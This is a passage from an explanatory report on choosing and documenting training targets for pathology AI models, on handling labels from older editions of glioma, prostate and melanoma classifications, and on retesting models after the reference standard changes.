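The perfect scores for low and high grade are the strongest reason for suspicion. An accuracy of 86% on three grades means about 33 mistakes among 237 patients. If "low grade" meant grade 2, as it usually does, the two-grade classifier must have put every patient on the correct side of the boundary between grades 2 and 3. Either the three-grade classifier made all its mistakes between grades 3 and 4, or the two-grade classifier avoided every mistake that the other made across the boundary between grades 2 and 3.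 Pathologists find this boundary hard to draw even when they can examine the tissue, and under the 2021 rules a tumour's grade can depend on a gene deletion that nobody can see on a scan.

Other MRI models have done much worse on similar tasks. Cheng describes one that predicted *IDH* mutations with an AUC of 0.972 when its developers trained and tested it on the same pool of patients, but only 0.764 across different datasets. *Multimodal fusion of pathology and radiology foundation models* reports how well models identified the three 2021 types, using a correlation score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model using only MRI scored 0.51, one using only slides scored 0.67, and the best combination of the two scored 0.73.

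Studies of slides have a similar weakness. According to *Applications of artificial intelligence in the analysis of histopathology images of gliomas*, none of the studies that relied only on the Atlas made sure that the training and test slides came from different hospitals, and only 13 of the 83 studies tested their models on slides from an outside pathology department.

The perfect scores therefore probably reflect leakage or an unusually easy set of patients, and they are weak evidence about the 2021 edition. The three-grade result is more believable, and the new grades may well be somewhat easier to predict from a scan. To show that the new categories are the reason, researchers would have to find the same advantage within each grade and at hospitals that contributed no training data.

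## Choosing the target and writing it down

Researchers who relabel a glioma archive under the 2021 edition have chosen that edition's categories as the model's target. They could instead use the same slides to train a model to predict a mutation, a panel's votes or the year of a patient's death. Each target needs different data and goes out of date in a different way.

Teams sometimes train a model for a different purpose than the one they state. Zeuner and Brinker (2026), in *AI Dermatology's Unfulfilled Promise*, observe that nearly all papers on AI for melanoma cite early detection as a motivation, but few researchers test for it beyond measuring overall diagnostic accuracy. A model could score well on that measure by recognising thick melanomas that a doctor would have noticed anyway.

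The table shows what six kinds of model might output for one prostate biopsy, which contains mostly separate, well-formed cancerous glands and a few small cribriform ones. The figures are invented.

| Target | Possible output | Data needed for each training case |
|---|---|---|
| Current edition's category | Grade Group 2 | A diagnosis made or updated under that edition |
| Spread of expert opinion | 70% would say Grade Group 2, 30% Grade Group 1 | Separate readings by several pathologists |
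| Three classes, one for disputed cases | Agreed cancer | Separate readings by several pathologists |
| Observable features | 95% well-formed glands, 5% small cribriform glands | Outlines or measurements of each feature |
| Molecular result | *PTEN* lost | A laboratory test |
| Later outcome | 6% chance of spread within ten years of radiotherapy | Treatment records and long follow-up |

### The current edition's category

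The current edition's categories are the natural target for software that helps a pathologist write today's report. Treatment guidelines refer to them, so doctors know what to do with the output. They are also the easiest target to defend to a regulator. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, notes that "opinion and practice within the medical, laboratory, and regulatory community" determine what counts as a reference standard, and the current edition has that community's backing.

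The model goes out of date when the edition of the diagnostic classification behind its labels is replaced. Even before then, it can only classify tissue by whether it meets that edition's definition of cancer, so it will count overdiagnosed tumours as cancer.

### The spread of expert opinion

If seven of ten pathologists call a biopsy Grade Group 2 and three call it Grade Group 1, a team can record 0.7 and 0.3 instead of the majority's answer. Researchers call these soft labels. The pathologists must all use the same edition of the grading criteria, or the proportions will mix disagreements between pathologists with differences between editions.

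Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, tested soft labels on 1,015 images of small prostate tissue samples. For each image, three pathologists from an international group of 54 outlined the features. Some models learned from soft labels, which kept all three opinions about each pixel, and others learned from the majority opinion. The researchers then converted the predicted features into Gleason patterns and measured how well the predicted areas overlapped with the pathologists', on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same standard penalty, the average overlap was 0.63 for soft labels and 0.17 for majority labels. Majority voting also left 13.6% of the tissue area unlabeled because no answer had a majority there.

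When the models learned Gleason patterns directly, soft labels made little difference. The pathologists mostly agreed on the patterns, so the soft labels and the majority labels were nearly the same.

Three readers give only a rough estimate of how much pathologists disagree. If half of all pathologists would report a certain feature, three chosen at random will still all agree a quarter of the time.

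Some teams have only one label per slide and assume a spread of grades around it. Nishio, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Label Distribution Learning for Automatic Cancer Grading of Histopathological Images of Prostate Cancer*, replaced each slide's grade with a bell curve, so that a slide graded 3 also counted partly as a 2 and a 4. They trained on 5,160 slides from a Dutch hospital and tested on 5,456 from a Swedish one. The best version raised accuracy from 24.7% to 40.7%, which is still poor. A version that divided the scale into fewer steps reached only 24.9%. The new models also used a larger network than the old one, so the curve may not explain the whole gain. Every curve had the same width, so clear cases were given as much uncertainty as difficult ones, and a model can't learn from these labels where experts disagree. The method may still make training less sensitive to labelling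 errors.

A model trained on real votes suits a laboratory that wants to know which cases need a second opinion. It will reproduce any strictness that the whole panel shares, and its percentages become outdated when the definition changes.

### A third class for disputed cases

Adamson and Welch proposed a simpler way to keep disagreement in the labels. Riboldi (2020) reports in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that they want a diverse panel of pathologists to read each slide and the model to learn three categories: everyone sees cancer, nobody sees cancer, or the panel disagrees. Riboldi adds that the pathologist should look more closely at a disputed lesion and that the oncologist should possibly take a more conservative approach. Adamson and Welch accept that AI can't resolve the ambiguities of early diagnosis, but hope it will help doctors and patients recognize them.

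The disputed class grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a certain kind of lesion cancer. Three pathologists will disagree about 27% of such lesions, and eight will disagree about 57%. A team could reduce this effect by fixing the number of readers or by requiring 90% agreement instead of unanimity.

The class could be very large. The eight specialists on Haggenmüller and colleagues' melanoma panel disagreed about 368 of 792 lesions, or 46%. Some of these disagreements were only about whether a melanoma was invasive, which Adamson and Welch would presumably count as agreement on cancer, so the class would contain at most 46% of that panel's lesions.

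In *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions to Exclude Melanoma*, Katz, O’Brien and colleagues (2021) discuss the proposal and warn that oversimplified classifications might keep learning algorithms from revealing anything new about the biology of disease. They prefer to group lesions by the treatment they need. The American skin study had used such a scheme, the five-class MPATH-Dx. Katz and colleagues, who were not on the panel that created it, extended it to other growths that doctors remove when they suspect melanoma, such as basal cell carcinoma.

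The objection is fair, because Adamson and Welch's "agreed cancer" class would group a deep melanoma with an undisputed melanoma in situ, although the two need different operations. But Katz and colleagues' own results show that extra classes don't remove the difficult cases. Between five and nine pathologists classified each of 217 lesions. They matched the majority on 88.6% of readings for the most harmless class and 50.8% for the next one, which contains moderately abnormal moles and was the class they were least confident about.

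*Revision of the Melanocytic Pathology Assessment Tool and Hierarchy for Diagnosis* (2023), by Barnhill, Elder and colleagues, dealt with the same problem by abolishing the class. It reduced the five MPATH-Dx classes to four and divided the moderately abnormal moles between the two lowest. The main test is whether at least five of the mole's cells have nuclei 1.5 times as large as those of nearby skin cells. In an earlier study, seven observers using similar criteria on 112 lesions reached substantial to excellent agreement.

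Each class in the new version comes with a treatment and an estimated chance that the lesion will progress, from 1 in 10,000 or less for class I to between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 for class IV. Barnhill and colleagues acknowledge that the available data limit these estimates.

Treatment classes suit a surgeon deciding how much more skin to remove. A researcher who wants to check whether patients with disputed lesions do better, as Adamson and Welch suggest, needs to know which lesions the experts disagreed on. A team that keeps each expert's vote can meet the needs of both the surgeon and the researcher.

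MPATH-Dx labels also need a version number. "Class III" meant a severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ in version 1.0, and it means a thin invasive melanoma in version 2.0. According to *Pre and post-analytical guidelines for the microscopic diagnosis of melanoma*, from the Brazilian Society of Pathology, pathologists rarely use the scheme in practice. Few such labels therefore exist, and most teams would have to derive the classes from ordinary diagnoses.

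### Features that any edition can use

A model can also identify features on the slide, with a separate set of rules assigning the diagnostic category. Mittmann and colleagues' model, GleasonXAI, marks features such as poorly formed glands and single cells, and a fixed table assigns each feature to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. This extra step did not reduce accuracy. The overlap with the pathologists' patterns was 0.713, compared with 0.691 for models trained directly on the patterns.

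Such a table makes some revisions easy to follow. When ISUP moved the remaining small cribriform glands from pattern 3 to pattern 4 in 2014, a team with a feature-based model could have changed one line of the table, but only if the model already distinguished small cribriform glands from large ones. A feature list drawn from current guidelines, as GleasonXAI's was, may leave out the feature that the next revision depends on.

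Pathologists also agree less about features than about grades. Within the groups of three pathologists, kappa ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 for Gleason patterns and from −0.05 to 0.86 for features. They had seen an earlier Gleason score for each image, which probably raised their agreement on patterns.

| Level of detail | Tissue area on which a majority agreed |
|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 97.5% |
| Feature | 86.4% |
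| Finer subdivision of the feature | 67.8% |

Disagreement about two features does no harm as long as both belong to the same pattern, but it will matter if a later edition puts them in different patterns. The rarest features are also hard to learn. GleasonXAI could not confidently identify comedonecrosis, a form of tissue death inside the tumour that pathologists need to report, partly because it had few examples.

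Features are a good target when the definition follows written rules that a computer can apply. They work less well when pathologists rely on a general impression that they can't break down into parts.

### A molecular result

Renaming a tumour does not change whether it has an *IDH* mutation. A model that predicts this mutation from slides would therefore have kept its target through both glioma revisions, although one mutation is not enough for a WHO diagnosis. The team needs a test result for every training case, and the mutation has to visibly affect the tissue. The team should also record which test the laboratory used, because a cheap stain and full sequencing can give different results.

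Elder suggests that molecular tests and special stains may help with the melanocytic lesions that pathologists find hardest to classify. Katz and colleagues mention two newer stains, PRAME and p16, that may help separate benign lesions from malignant ones. But researchers who validate a marker only on clear cases can't assume it gives the right answer for disputed ones. To validate it on disputed cases, they would need to know what happened to the patients.

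### A later outcome

A model trained on outcomes learns from what happened to patients after the biopsy. In *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022) built one of the largest models of this kind. They used data from five American-led randomised trials that enrolled men with localised prostate cancer between 1992 and 2008. Of the 7,764 men in the trials, 5,654 had usable slides, and the median follow-up was 11.4 years.

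The team cut the slides into small squares and trained a network, without any labels, to recognise altered copies of the same square. The network described each square with 128 numbers, which the team averaged over all of a man's tissue. A second program learned to predict one outcome from these averages and the man's age, PSA level, tumour stage and Gleason grades (the total score and its two parts). The team trained six such models on 80% of the men and tested them on the rest.

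The table compares the models with the risk groups of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which doctors assign from the PSA level, Gleason score and stage. It gives the AUC for 931 test patients whose slides all came from before treatment. An AUC of 0.83 means roughly that, if one man's cancer spread and another's didn't, the model gave the first man the higher risk 83% of the time.

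| Outcome | NCCN risk groups | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant organs within 5 years | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Spread to distant organs within 10 years | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| PSA relapse within 5 years | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Death from prostate cancer within 10 years | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Death from any cause within 10 years | 0.57 | 0.65 |

These are substantial improvements, but the test was not fully independent, because its patients came from the same trials as the training patients. The team also selected the test set so that the NCCN groups would predict spread within five years with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.75, as in earlier studies. The comparison therefore partly depends on that choice.

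The model still depends on expert labels, because Gleason grades are among its inputs. If a pathologist today gives a score of 7 to a tumour that would have scored 6 in 1995, the model may overestimate the man's risk. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification in Localized Prostate Cancer* (Hassan, El Meligy and Talaat, 2026) describes a later model whose listed inputs are slide images, age, PSA level and stage. A change in the grading rules would not affect those inputs.

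### Treatment changes the outcome

Every man in the five trials had radiotherapy, so the records can't show which cancers would have stayed harmless without it. Suppose there are two kinds of tumour:

| Tumour | Spreads without treatment | Spreads after radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 3% |

A model trained on treated men will correctly predict a low risk for both kinds. If a doctor skips radiotherapy because the predicted risk is low, men with tumour B will have a 40% chance of spread. The target should therefore include the treatment, as in "spread within ten years of radiotherapy". A model with this target can't identify overdiagnosis.

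Randomised trials can show who benefits from a treatment, because patients are assigned to it at random. Hassan and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Spratt and others, who trained a model to identify men who benefit from adding four months of hormone therapy to radiotherapy. They tested it on 1,594 men from another trial. Hormone therapy cut the rate of cancer spread by about two-thirds among men the model had marked as likely to benefit, and had no significant benefit among the others. A similar model for longer hormone therapy suggested that about a third of men with high-risk disease could avoid 24 extra months of it. But all these men also had radiotherapy, so neither study shows whose tumour doctors could have left untreated.

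Without a trial, researchers can try to correct for the way doctors choose treatments. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantified treatment effect at the individual level*, using records of more than 35,000 men. Their method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. If only 20% of similar men had surgery, each one who did counts as 1/0.2 = 5 men. This balances the groups on everything in the records. It can't correct for something the surgeon noticed but nobody recorded, such as a patient's frailty.

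Men under active surveillance come closest to showing what untreated tumours do. But so few of them die of prostate cancer that a model could not learn much from their deaths. Men also leave surveillance for treatment when their disease seems to be getting worse, so researchers rarely see what the more dangerous tumours would have done without it.

### Waiting for outcomes, and other causes of death

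In December 2026, a team can know ten-year outcomes only for patients diagnosed by the end of 2016, and both treatment and grading have changed since then. The team could use an earlier outcome, such as a PSA relapse, but many relapses never harm the patient. Treatment can also affect when a relapse shows, because hormone therapy suppresses PSA. In one of Esteva and colleagues' trials, every man had hormone therapy and follow-up was short, so some men's PSA may not have recovered in time for a relapse to show.

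Some patients also die of other causes before the outcome can happen. For example, in a group of 100 men aged 75, 40 might die of something else within ten years, before their cancer spreads, and the cancer might spread in 12 of the other 60. A man like them would then have a 12% chance of his cancer spreading within ten years. If the 40 had survived and had the same risk as the others, the figure would have been 20%.

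The 12% figure helps a patient decide whether treatment is worth it, and it is the relevant figure for overdiagnosis, which depends on what happens in the patient's lifetime. The 20% figure describes the tumour better and is easier to apply to younger men. A specification has to state which one the model predicts, because common statistical methods can give either. Esteva and colleagues allowed for other causes of death when they calculated their AUCs.

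Death from any cause avoids this problem, but it is a poor target for a tumour model because a prostate slide can't show other conditions that can cause death, such as heart disease. Of the 5,654 men, 3,404 died during follow-up, and the AUC for this outcome was the lowest in the table.

Hassan and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of prostate AI. Most found that the AI ranked patients better than conventional methods did. Fewer checked calibration, meaning whether about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but could frighten many men into treatment.

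### What to do with old labels

Whichever target a team chooses, most of its archive will probably carry labels from earlier editions. The team can deal with them in this order:

1. Keep the pathologist's original words and measurements, and never overwrite them.
2. Attach the edition to each label, or write "unknown".
3. Convert the label if a lookup table or a recorded measurement leaves only one possible answer under the new edition.
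4. If several answers remain possible, record all of them. A bare "Gleason 7" becomes "Grade Group 2 or 3".
5. If nothing narrows the answer, write "unknown" for the new category and keep the slide.
6. Reread as many of the unresolved cases as the budget allows, starting with probable boundary cases.

A model can learn from a label such as "Grade Group 2 or 3". The training penalty is then −log(*p*₂ + *p*₃), where *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the model's probabilities for the two grades. The penalty increases as the model gives more probability to other grades, but it doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability between these two.

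In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) measured how useful old labels are, using photographs of plants and animals. They had 50,000 images labelled with 123 broad groups and another 50,000 labelled with 810 species, and tested how well models could name the species.

| Use of the 50,000 old images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 65.7% |
| Start from a model trained on them, then use only new images | 73.6% |
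| Also keep the old images, but ignore their labels | 79.6% |
| Keep the old labels as a separate output | 83.0% |
| Also tell the model which species belong to which group | 84.3% |
| Relabel all of them by species | 84.5% |

Using the old labels therefore worked almost as well as relabelling and saved the labelling work. Lin and colleagues also found that labelling new images works better than relabelling the same number of old ones. That advice suits photographs better than cancer slides, since an old slide may come with twenty years of patient follow-up.

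The species fell entirely within the old groups, as the two new types of bile duct cancer fall within the old one. Revisions that merge categories or move thresholds are harder to handle. In street scenes whose classes had been both split and merged, telling the model how the old and new classes were related worked no better than giving it a separate output for the old labels. *CLEO* (2024) also reports that methods for adding new classes have shortcomings when existing classes change.

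Another option is to give the model the edition as an input and set it to the current edition when doctors use the model. If a label could have come from either of two editions, training can average the model's answers for both, weighted by how likely it is that each edition was used.

A model given the edition as an input may ignore it if something in the image, such as a trace of the scanner, already reveals the edition. To prevent this, pathologists can label a few hundred slides under both editions, and the team can include each slide in the training data twice, once with each edition and its label. The image is identical both times, so only the edition can explain a difference in the labels. The slides should include plenty of cases near the boundaries between categories.

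The time required depends on the archive. Suppose a team has 7,000 old slides. It can assign the new category from the reports for 6,000 of them, but someone would have to reread the other 1,000. Checking a report takes one minute and reading a slide takes five.

| Choice | Time | Old labels kept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the old cases | None | 0 | Loses the patients with the longest follow-up |
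| Mix old and new labels | None | 7,000 | The model learns a blend |
| Make the edition an input | Up to 117 hours | 7,000 | Also needs some slides labelled under both editions |
| Convert, and mark the rest unknown | 117 hours | 6,000 | Most of the missing labels are boundary cases |
| Convert, and reread the rest | 200 hours | 7,000 | The new readers may be stricter than the old ones |
| Reread everything | 583 hours | 7,000 | Same, and much more expensive |

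In this example, the extra 83 hours for rereading the last 1,000 slides are probably the best use of time, because those slides contain most of the information about where the new boundary lies. Discarding the old diagnoses makes sense when they are very unreliable, as with the lowest Gleason scores from the 1960s, or when new cases are plentiful and nobody needs long follow-up. Even then, the team can keep the images for the kind of label-free training that Esteva and colleagues used.

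### Two specifications for a prostate biopsy model

Suppose the WHO decides that Grade Group 1 is no longer cancer. The table compares two specifications that a team might have written beforehand.

| Field | Specification 1 | Specification 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Cancer" or "no cancer" | The area of each listed gland feature, and the Grade Group calculated from it |
| Definition | The pathologist's diagnosis | ISUP 2019 |
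| Labels | The word "cancer" in the final report | Outlines by three pathologists, all kept, with dates |
| Use of the word "cancer" | In the labels and the output | Only in a display table: "Grade Groups 1–5: cancer (WHO 2022)" |
| Purpose | Detecting prostate cancer | Helping a pathologist grade a needle biopsy |
| Not intended for | Not stated | Predicting harm or choosing treatment |
| If only a name changes | Not stated | Edit the display table |
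| If a feature moves to another grade | Not stated | Recalculate the grades |
| If a new feature or test is needed | Not stated | Stop using the grades until new labels are ready |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 biopsies, 500 are benign, 200 are Grade Group 1 and 300 are higher grades. Both models work perfectly before the change. Afterwards, the first model still labels 500 biopsies as cancer, and 200 of those labels are wrong. Changing its cut-off won't help, because it never learned to separate Grade Group 1 from the higher grades. If the dataset kept only the word "cancer", someone has to go back to the original report for every positive biopsy to find the grade.

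After the renaming, a team using the second specification edits one line of the display table and leaves the model unchanged. This specification requires a lot of annotation, and the model will be weak on rare features. A model that predicts the Grade Group directly would need less annotation and could also stay unchanged after the renaming, as long as the word "cancer" appeared only in the display table. However, it would be out of date after another change like the 2014 regrading of small cribriform glands.

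The second specification also needs a rule for labels that pathologists make after the renaming, because the new name may change how they grade borderline tumours. Even if the written grading rules are the same, the team should treat those labels as a separate edition until a blinded rereading shows that the pathologists' threshold hasn't changed.

Under either specification, the model's output would not show whether a man can safely go without treatment. To show that, the output would have to be something like "chance of spread within ten years under active surveillance, allowing for death from other causes", and the team would need many more surveillance patients with long follow-up.

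## Testing a model after the reference standard has changed

When a committee revises a definition, the reference standard changes, and a model's score can rise or fall even though the model has not changed. A team evaluating the model therefore has to work out how much of the change in score comes from the revision.

### How a score falls while the model stands still

Suppose a model sorts slides into "cancer" and "not cancer", and its answers match the old edition on 950 of 1,000 slides. A new edition reverses the correct answer for 100 of them. If the revision has nothing to do with the model's mistakes, it reverses 95 of the 950 answers that used to match and 5 of the 50 that didn't. The model loses 95 matches and gains five:

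950 − 95 + 5 = 860

The score drops from 95% to 86%, although the model gives every slide the same answer as before.

In practice, the model's mistakes and the label changes are probably related, because revisions mostly affect boundary cases and models make many of their mistakes there. If all 50 mistakes were among the 100 reversed slides, the model would lose 50 matches, gain 50 and still score 95%. If none were, its score would fall to 85%.

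### Why a rise is just as ambiguous

Changing the labels can also raise a model's score. Suppose a model is right about 95% of slides, but pathologists made random mistakes on 10% of the labels. The model scores 86% against those labels. If a panel then corrects every label, the model's score rises to 95%.

A score can also rise because the new edition happens to draw the boundary where the model already drew it. It can rise because the sizes of the categories changed, as they may have when the gliomas in Moodi and colleagues' study were regraded, or because the team discarded the slides it couldn't relabel, which are often the hardest ones.

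A rise in measured accuracy after relabeling is least informative when the model's predictions influenced the new labels. Suppose pathologists reread only the slides on which the model and the old label disagree. With two classes, every label they change will match the model's prediction, and they will miss any mistakes that the model and the old labels share.

*An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an unchanged model's score can vary. The team compared a grading tool with 10 pathologists on 227 slides from Cologne and with 11 on 159 slides from Wiener Neustadt, Austria. The tool's average kappa with the individual pathologists was 0.77 for the Cologne slides and 0.72 for the Austrian ones. When the team kept only slides on which at least six pathologists agreed, and used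 their shared answer as the reference, kappa rose to 0.90 and 0.86. This restriction removed a third of the Cologne slides and almost a quarter of the Austrian ones.

### The PANDA challenge

The best-known test of prostate grading models began as a contest on the website Kaggle, in which 1,010 teams from 65 countries competed to grade prostate biopsies between April and July 2020. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, called PANDA (Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment). The teams trained their models on 10,616 biopsies from the Netherlands and Sweden. The organisers then chose 15 teams, reran their software and tested it on biopsies the teams had never seen.

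The reference grades came from different people in each part of the data:

| Biopsies | Number | Source of the reference grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch training set | 5,160 | Routine hospital reports |
| Swedish training set | 5,456 | One specialist |
| Dutch internal test | 333 | Consensus of three specialists |
| Swedish internal test | 212 | Four specialists |
| American external test | 741 | Two specialists from a panel of six, plus a third if they disagreed |
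| Swedish external test | 330 | One specialist |

The measure was quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. The 15 models averaged 0.93 on the internal tests, 0.862 on the American external test and 0.868 on the Swedish one.

The specialist who graded the Swedish external test had also graded the Swedish training set, so the models could have scored well there partly by learning one person's habits. But they did almost as well on the American biopsies, which other people had graded. On 237 of these biopsies, the models averaged 0.828 and 20 American general pathologists averaged 0.820. This is good evidence that models trained on European labels can reproduce the grades of North American specialists about as well as general pathologists can.

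It is much weaker evidence about which edition a model follows, because weighted kappa hardly registers a change of one grade. Take 600 biopsies, 100 of them benign and 100 in each of the five Grade Groups, and a model that grades them all correctly. A revision then moves 30 biopsies from Group 1 to Group 2. The observed squared differences add up to 30, while chance alone would give about 3,440, so

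weighted kappa = 1 − 30/3,440 = 0.99

The model is now wrong about 30 of the 130 biopsies in Group 2, and its score has dropped by 0.01.

Agreement with specialists also can't show that the specialists' grades identify dangerous tumours. When European specialists regraded American biopsies and Americans regraded European ones, each panel's majority vote matched the other region's reference grades with a kappa of about 0.94. But specialists who use the same grading definitions will also share any faults in those definitions. Bulten and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the models' grades with patients' outcomes.

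The models' most common error on the external tests was to grade benign tissue as Grade Group 1 cancer. A typical model correctly identified only 75% of the 254 benign American biopsies as benign and reported cancer in the other 63 or so. If Group 1 stopped counting as cancer, grading a benign biopsy as Group 1 would no longer be an error in a test of cancer detection. Grading a Group 1 biopsy as Group 2, which currently counts as correct in such a test, would become a false alarm.

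Several leading teams had also "cleaned" their training labels. Their software looked for biopsies whose recorded grade was far from the model's prediction, then removed or relabelled them, often in several rounds. This can correct mistakes, but it could also erase a minority of labels made under a different edition, since those would look like mistakes too. The organisers withheld the test labels from the teams, so the cleaning couldn't directly inflate the test scores.

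Tolkach and colleagues later ran the winning PANDA model on their own two sets, where it scored 0.72 and 0.69, lower than in the competition. The model was the same, but these sets contained only slides with cancer, and the reference was a series of individual pathologists instead of a panel.

### Prostate grading models in 2025 and 2026

*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* is one of the largest recent tests, with 10,366 biopsy cores from 1,028 Swedish men. The slides dated from 1998 to 2015, so pathologists regraded them all under the 2014 rules, which match the labels the model had learned from. The model's weighted kappa depended heavily on which cores the team counted:

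| Cores | Reference | Model | Pathologists with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including benign | One pathologist | 0.86 | – |
| Cancerous only | One pathologist | 0.71 and 0.68 in two groups of patients | – |
| 347 chosen at random | Three pathologists | 0.90 | 0.90–0.94 |
| 548 cancerous cores on which two pathologists had disagreed | Three pathologists | 0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |

Much of the 0.86 therefore reflects the easier task of telling benign tissue from cancer. The last row makes the model look slightly better than it should, because the team picked those cores for disagreement between two of the pathologists. Choosing cores this way lowers the pathologists' agreement with each other but not necessarily their agreement with the model.

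The team also trained two general-purpose foundation models, UNI and Virchow2, for grading on the same data. Both did about as well as the specialised model on recent slides but worse on older ones. All the slides had been regraded under one set of rules, so a change of definition can't explain the decline. Ageing stains or older laboratory methods are more likely causes.

Another recent study, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, gives a kappa of 0.5 between an AI tool and pathologists at one site and 0.4 at another. In a separate exercise, the study's own pathologists reached 0.63 with one another. These figures can't be compared directly with 0.86 because they use ordinary kappa, which treats a disagreement between Groups 4 and 5 as seriously as one between benign tissue and Group 5. The paper notes that agreement would have been higher if Groups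 4 and 5 had counted as one.

Small tests can also give very good results. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, the AI found cancer on all 109 cancerous slides and correctly cleared 38 of 41 benign ones. Eleven pathologists, judged by their consensus, missed two cancers and correctly cleared 39 of the benign slides. With so few slides, these differences could easily be due to chance.

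Researchers have also begun to test models outside Europe and North America. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) describes a test of three models on biopsies from Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, with reference grades from three pathologists. The team released all 1,017 slide images, so other researchers can regrade them when the grading rules next change.

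The best grading models now agree with specialists about as well as specialists agree with one another, if they all follow the same rules.

### Comparing grades with recurrence

One study seems to show a model doing better than the experts. *Tumor evolution metrics predict recurrence beyond 10 years* (Fernandez-Mateos, Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of grades for 250 men with high-risk or locally advanced prostate cancer. All the men had radiotherapy and hormone treatment in the same trial, and the median follow-up was 12.5 years.

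| Who graded | When and how | Did time to recurrence differ between Grade Groups? |
|---|---|---|
| The original pathologists | 1997–2012, under the rules of the time | Not significantly |
| One specialist | 2017–2018, core by core, under the 2014 rules | Not significantly |
| A deep learning classifier | From 1,923 slide images, converted to the 2014 groups | Yes (P = 0.023) |

The classifier was trained on 3,168 gland regions that people had outlined by hand on 42 slides from the same trial and labelled as normal, precancerous, or Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. It never received any information about recurrence, so it learned to recognise the patterns that pathologists already use rather than signs of danger that they miss.

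A more likely explanation is the way the team combined the slides. For each man, it averaged the grades of all his cancerous slides, giving more weight to slides with more tumour, and rounded the result down. A man was therefore placed in Group 5 only if all his cancerous slides were in Group 5. If he had six slides with equal amounts of tumour, five in Group 5 and one in Group 4, the average would be 4.83, which would put him in Group 4.

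Both sets of pathologists put more men in Group 5 than in any other group. The classifier put more in Group 4, and both sets of pathologists had placed most of those men in Group 5. The averaging rule thus divided a large high-risk group into men whose tumour was uniformly Group 5 and men whose tumour was more mixed. Fernandez-Mateos and colleagues say the rule explains part of the disagreement and suggest that Group 5 might need to be split in two.

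A fairer comparison would apply the same averaging to the specialist's core-by-core grades. If those then predicted recurrence as well as the classifier's grades did, the advantage would come from the averaging, not the classifier. The researchers would also need to test the difference between the two sets of grades directly, because two almost equally good predictors can produce one significant and one non-significant result. After adjustment for other risk factors, none of the three sets of grades significantly predicted how soon the cancer would spread to other organs.

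Hassan and colleagues list a 2024 study of 777 men treated with surgery, in which AI grades and pathologists' grades predicted metastasis equally well. Both had a C-index of 0.77, meaning that in about 77% of comparable pairs of patients, the grades ranked the patient whose cancer spread sooner as higher risk.

The classifier was more useful for measuring how closely a tumour's two main Gleason patterns were mixed together, which pathologists don't routinely record. Fernandez-Mateos and colleagues calculated this from the output of the classifier, which had learned from the labels to find the patterns. Men with more mixing had earlier recurrences, even after adjustment for PSA, stage and the specialist's grade.

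*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* also checked its model's grades against deaths from prostate cancer in 965 men. Men whom the model placed in Groups 3 to 5 were significantly more likely to die of the disease than men in Group 1. The death rate was about 27% higher in Group 2 than in Group 1, but the difference could have been due to chance. The model found no cancer in 58 men who had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, and 18 of them died of it. The team had no comparable overall grades from pathologists, so the result doesn't show whether the model's grades predict death better or worse than a pathologist's.

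### A procedure for retesting

A team can prepare most of this test before a revision arrives:

1. State the edition beside every score, along with the measure, the cases and the people who graded them. "0.86, weighted kappa, benign cores included, ISUP 2014, one specialist" can be compared with a later result. "0.86 agreement with experts" can't.
2. Score boundary cases separately, and collect enough of them. If a model is right about 80% of 50 boundary cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 200 cases, the range narrows to about 74–86%.
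3. Compare the model with the spread among experts. Several pathologists should grade the same cases independently under the same edition. When the team compares one of them with the majority, it should leave that person's own vote out of the majority.
4. Score the same answers under both editions. The same pathologists should supply both sets of labels, or a difference in strictness between two groups of readers will look like an effect of the revision.
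5. Check the outcomes of the patients who changed category. If the revision moved the right tumours, men who moved up a grade should have done worse than those who stayed behind. The team shouldn't compare survival within each grade before and after the revision, because the Will Rogers phenomenon can improve both figures without helping anyone.
6. Decide in advance what will trigger a retest. The list should include the publication of a new edition, the date on which the hospital adopts it, a new scanner, and a fall in agreement on a regular sample of newly labelled cases.

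Scoring under both editions separates a change in the definition from a change in the model. For the model that fell from 95% to 86%, the results would look like this:

| Slides | Matches under the old edition | Matches under the new edition |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with the same answer in both editions | 855 (95%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 with a different answer | 95 (95%) | 5 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 860 (86%) |

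The whole loss comes from the 100 reversed slides. Slides whose answer stayed the same can also serve as a control for later problems. If the model starts to do worse on new slides of this kind, the revision can't be the reason, and the team should look at the scanner, the stains or the mix of patients.

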